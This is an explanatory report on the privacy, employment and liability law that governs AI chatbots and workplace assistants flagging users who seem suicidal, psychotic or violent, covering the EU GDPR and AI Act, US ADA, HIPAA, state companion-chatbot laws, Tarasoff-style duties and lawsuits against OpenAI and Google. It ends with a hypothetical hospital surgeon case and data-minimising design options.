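Reports to the police about threats against others may affect what people confide about themselves. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman who allegedly threatened a sheriff's office in a chat with Claude. According to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), the arrest report attributes the discovery to automated flagging followed by human review, although Anthropic had not confirmed the case. A reader who sees the headline may not notice that the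 case concerned violence rather than suicide, and may tell a chatbot less about either.

The distinction between harming oneself and harming others also works poorly for pilots. A pilot who wrote that he intended to crash an airliner would clearly be a threat to others, but one who wrote that he was hearing voices and flying in the morning, without threatening anyone or mentioning suicide, would probably not meet OpenAI's published test for calling the police or its test for alerting a trusted contact.

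## Privacy law and who may be told

No law clearly requires an AI company to tell anyone about that pilot, and several laws limit whom it may tell. The limits depend on where the user lives and who runs the software. As of December 2026, employers face the strictest rules, at least as the laws are written, and consumer chatbot companies in the United States have the most freedom.

### Guesses about health in the European Union

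The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations from processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies. A flag that marks a user as possibly suicidal is health data, even if the user never mentioned an illness. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data revealing a sensitive fact indirectly is protected in the same way as data stating it directly. In 2023, it held that the protection applies whether or not the inference is correct. A deployer therefore needs a legal justification for its false flags too, and a wrongly flagged user can ask to see the flag and have it corrected.

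Every use of personal data needs a general legal basis. Health data also needs an exception, and four are realistic here:

- **Explicit consent.** A chatbot company or app maker can ask for this at sign-up. Naming a trusted contact in ChatGPT works in a similar way. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because a worker who fears for their job is not free to refuse.
- **Employment law.** An employer may process health data if national law or a collective agreement authorizes it and includes safeguards.
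- **Occupational medicine.** A company doctor bound by professional secrecy may assess whether someone is fit to work.
- **Vital interests.** A deployer may use the data to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent.

The last exception suits an emergency better than routine scanning of everyone's conversations. It is unclear whether the exception covers a user who has a suicide plan but is capable of refusing help. A consumer company will therefore depend mainly on explicit consent, which people who hide their distress may be least willing to give. An app maker has the same problem and also needs a contract that limits what the model's supplier does with the text.

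These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. The Council of European Dentists (2026) warned that companies could then analyze data that no longer counted as personal, sell it or use it to train AI. On October 21, 2026, the member states agreed on their negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position keeps the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

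Other parts of the proposal remain in dispute. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects to a new exception that would let sensitive data stay in an AI system if removing it would take disproportionate effort. In *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, Turki (2026) describes a study in which a trade union institute concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers have defended themselves against the company by using their right to see their data, and a worker could use the same right to discover a hidden flag. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the current GDPR applies for now.

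### Typing rhythm and plain text at work

The EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education since February 2, 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system to the ban, limiting it to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, although the ban's wording does not mention such data.

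Under the Act, biometric data comes from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioral characteristics. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines include typing style, along with facial expressions and posture. Software that inferred a surgeon's despair from her typing rhythm would therefore fall under the ban, because the length of her pauses between keys is a measurement of how she moves. Software that inferred it from her words probably would not, since the words would be the same whoever typed them. According to CMS, another law firm, the guidelines list text-only systems among their examples of what remains legal. An employer could make a lawful text detector unlawful by adding typing speed, because the combined system would use biometric data.

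The exceptions are narrow. Lewis Silkin (2025) explains that tiredness counts as a physical state, not an emotion, so software may detect a pilot's fatigue to prevent an accident. But the Commission says the medical exception does not cover a system meant to detect burnout or depression at work. An airline could therefore use typing rhythm to detect a pilot's exhaustion but not his depression, even if depression was keeping him awake.

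Employers should not rely too heavily on the distinction between typing and text. One of the Commission's examples of text analysis is software that judges the tone of an article, which is far less intrusive than reading employees' private messages for signs of illness. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that the Court of Justice has the final word. About a year after the guidelines appeared, no authority had announced any action under the Act's bans, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

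The amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 did not change this ban. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images. They also postponed the rules for high-risk employment systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Those rules could cover software that monitors employees' behavior, even if it reads only text.

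### Employers and chatbot companies in the United States

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), an employer with at least 15 staff may not ask employees about a disability or require a medical examination unless doing so is "job-related and consistent with business necessity." Many mental illnesses count as disabilities. In practice, the employer needs objective evidence that a medical condition is impairing someone's work or making them dangerous. An employee who hides an illness and keeps doing excellent work gives the employer little such evidence.

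No court appears to have decided whether software that reads staff messages for signs of depression makes a medical inquiry. An employer could argue that it asked nothing and the employee volunteered the information. If a court agreed, the employee might lose the ADA's confidentiality protection, which covers what an employer learns through a medical inquiry or examination. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that a company had not made a medical inquiry when it asked an absent worker what was wrong and learned that he had migraines. The ADA therefore did not stop the company from telling prospective employers about them.

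If the scanning counts as an inquiry, the employer may have broken the law by scanning. It would also have to keep the result in a separate medical file and could tell a supervisor only about necessary restrictions or adjustments to the job. The ADA allows voluntary health programs, so a screening that employees choose to take is more likely to be lawful than one that runs without their knowledge.

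HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers health insurers, most health care providers and contractors that handle patient data for them. A consumer chatbot company is usually none of these, even if users share intimate details. But if a clinic gives patients an app as part of their care, HIPAA generally covers the app's maker as a contractor.

Other laws still apply to chatbot companies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalize companies that break their privacy promises, and in 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle charges that it had shared users' health data with advertisers. Washington State's health data law explicitly covers information that a company infers about someone's health.

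### State laws on companion chatbots

Some states now require companion chatbots to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, with New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), in force since November 2025.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Covered systems | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Systems that remember users, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a personal dialogue |
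| Main exemptions | Bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or productivity | Customer service, internal business systems, and tools marketed mainly for efficiency or research |
| Crisis procedure | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, and publish the procedure | Make reasonable efforts to detect such statements and refer the user to a crisis service |
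| Reports to the state | Yearly from July 2027: the number of referral notices and the procedures used, with no personal information | None |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

Neither law requires the operator to contact a relative, an employer or the police. Neither mentions psychosis or mania, and a remark as vague as the imaginary physician's would probably not trigger a referral. Both states would exempt an assistant that a hospital provides only for work.

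General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. California exempts a bot only if its sole use is business or similar work, so a chatbot that helps with spreadsheets and also talks with users about their troubles could be covered. New York counts a system as a companion only if it asks unprompted questions about emotions. A company might therefore avoid New York's law by keeping its chatbot from asking users how they feel, even though a gentle question is the most justified response when evidence of a crisis is weak.

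California's yearly count of notices will be hard to interpret because one distressed user may receive ten, a novelist may receive several without being in distress, and people whom the software misses will not be counted. Operators must measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods," but the Daily Journal notes that the law does not explain which methods are suitable.

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted 12 states with such laws by June. All require crisis referrals, and most exempt internal business systems. The laws in Georgia and Washington cover self-harm related to eating disorders. Those in Oregon and Washington take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Operators there must publish their reports on their own websites instead of sending them to a state office (Morgan Lewis, 2026). Canada's Bill C-34, which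 was still a bill in October, would require procedures for suicide, self-harm and violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026).

### The duty to protect others

Therapists may have to do more than offer a helpline number. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists who conclude, or should conclude, that a patient is likely to attack an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Therapists in California can now meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the intended victim and the police. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) counts 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect and 17 that permit therapists to disclose a threat. The Germanwings co-pilot's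 doctors, by contrast, risked prosecution if they disclosed information about him.

The duty to warn concerns danger to other people. In a 1978 case brought by the parents of a patient who had died, a California appeals court refused to extend it to suicide. A therapist must still treat a suicidal patient competently and can usually break confidentiality in an emergency, but these are different from a general duty to warn the family.

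No court is known to have imposed a *Tarasoff* duty on an AI company. The most important test concerns the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026, which killed eight people. OpenAI had suspended the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it judged that the conversations did not meet its threshold for doing so. British Columbia sued in California in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected their own staff's recommendation to notify the police.

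*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against OpenAI in that court. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits by victims and families (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It wants a Canadian court to hear the dispute. In a Florida case about another shooting, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

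Lior favors a narrow duty to warn. AI companies promise users less confidentiality than therapists do, so such a duty would conflict less with their other obligations. But their reviewers lack a therapist's training, many threats name no victim, and monitoring so many users would produce many false alarms. A broad duty could also reward companies that stop monitoring, since they cannot warn about what they never saw. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse, but that too is untested.

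Lior also sees reasons to extend the duty to self-harm. In the lawsuit over a man's death after conversations with Gemini, his father alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks and never restricted it. Zane Shamblin's parents cite the information OpenAI had accumulated about his suicidal thoughts as evidence of negligence, according to McGuireWoods (2025). If such arguments succeed, a company that detects a crisis and does nothing may be in a worse legal position than one that never monitored for crises.

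Legislatures have required less than these lawsuits seek. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend their crisis procedures to users who express a wish to harm others, but MultiState describes a duty to refer the user to help, not to warn a possible victim. Even a *Tarasoff* duty might not cover the pilot who hears voices, because he has threatened nobody.

### A hospital's assistant flags a surgeon

Suppose a surgeon whose operations are going well is editing a presentation with her US hospital's AI assistant. She writes that she can't see the point of planning past spring, and the assistant flags her.

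If the flag goes to her head of department, he learns about a possible illness but has little evidence of impairment. One ambiguous remark is unlikely to justify a compulsory psychiatric examination under the ADA. HIPAA would not keep the flag from him, because it protects the hospital's patients but excludes the employment records a hospital keeps about its staff.

The flag could lead to a report to the licensing board in two ways. The head of department may have a duty to report impaired colleagues, and he might report her to be safe even though the flag suggests only illness. The hospital must also report her to the board and a federal database if it restricts her right to operate for more than 30 days over her competence or conduct, or if she gives up that right while under investigation. Ordinary medical leave does not require a report, so it matters whether she gets help before or after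 the hospital opens an investigation.

A court could also obtain the flag. If a patient sued over an operation, the patient's lawyer could demand the surgeon's messages. Federal courts protect confidential conversations with a licensed psychotherapist, but a workplace assistant is not one. Many states protect the records of hospital committees that review doctors' work, but that protection would probably not cover the surgeon's original messages. If the hospital had ignored the flag, the patient could argue that the hospital knew about the danger.

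The outcome changes if the flag goes only to an outside counseling service whose contract bars it from telling the hospital except in immediate danger. A clinician there calls the surgeon, and her head of department is not told. The board would normally learn of her illness only if she refused help and seemed unsafe to practice. Once she becomes a patient, what she says has much stronger protection in court, and some states exempt treating clinicians from reporting her. But the hospital still has the message that triggered the flag unless it deletes it, and she may distrust a service the hospital pays for.

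In the EU, a company doctor could play a similar role. The doctor would assess the surgeon and normally tell the hospital only whether she was fit to work and what restrictions she needed, not her diagnosis.

### Ways to store and share less

Deployers can reduce what a manager, court or hacker could obtain, but each method makes the system less able to help.

| Design | What it protects | What it loses |
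|---|---|---|
| Detect signs during the conversation and store no flag | Nobody can later find or demand a list of flagged users | Comparison over weeks, human review, follow-up and the means to check for errors |
| Delete flags and messages after a short time | Fewer records for a manager, court or hacker to obtain | Slow changes, and evidence for a family or investigator |
| Keep only total counts | Managers cannot see who was flagged, if the group is large | Any way to contact the people behind the numbers |
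| Send flags to an outside service | The employer does not handle the case | The employer's ability to adjust the person's duties, and some speed |

A deployer that stores no flag is still subject to the GDPR, because the software processes health data, if only for a moment. Omitting the flag also helps little if the conversation stays in the user's history, because the company still has the evidence for its conclusion.

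A 30-day limit would weaken detection for the imaginary physician. When she sounded hopeless in week 8, her remark about sleeping badly would be about 35 days old and would have been deleted, leaving two cues instead of three. A court can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025 a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. In the EU, employers whose systems count as high-risk will generally have to keep logs for at least six months once the postponed rules apply.

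Reporting totals instead of names protects people only in large groups. If a report shows one flag in a surgical team of six, colleagues will try to guess who was flagged. A hospital could withhold any number below ten, but it would then learn nothing about its small departments.

An outside service would also need the surgeon's work schedule to tell insomnia from a night shift. If the hospital sent the schedules of all its staff, it would not learn whom the service was checking, but the service would hold data about thousands of people it had no reason to contact.
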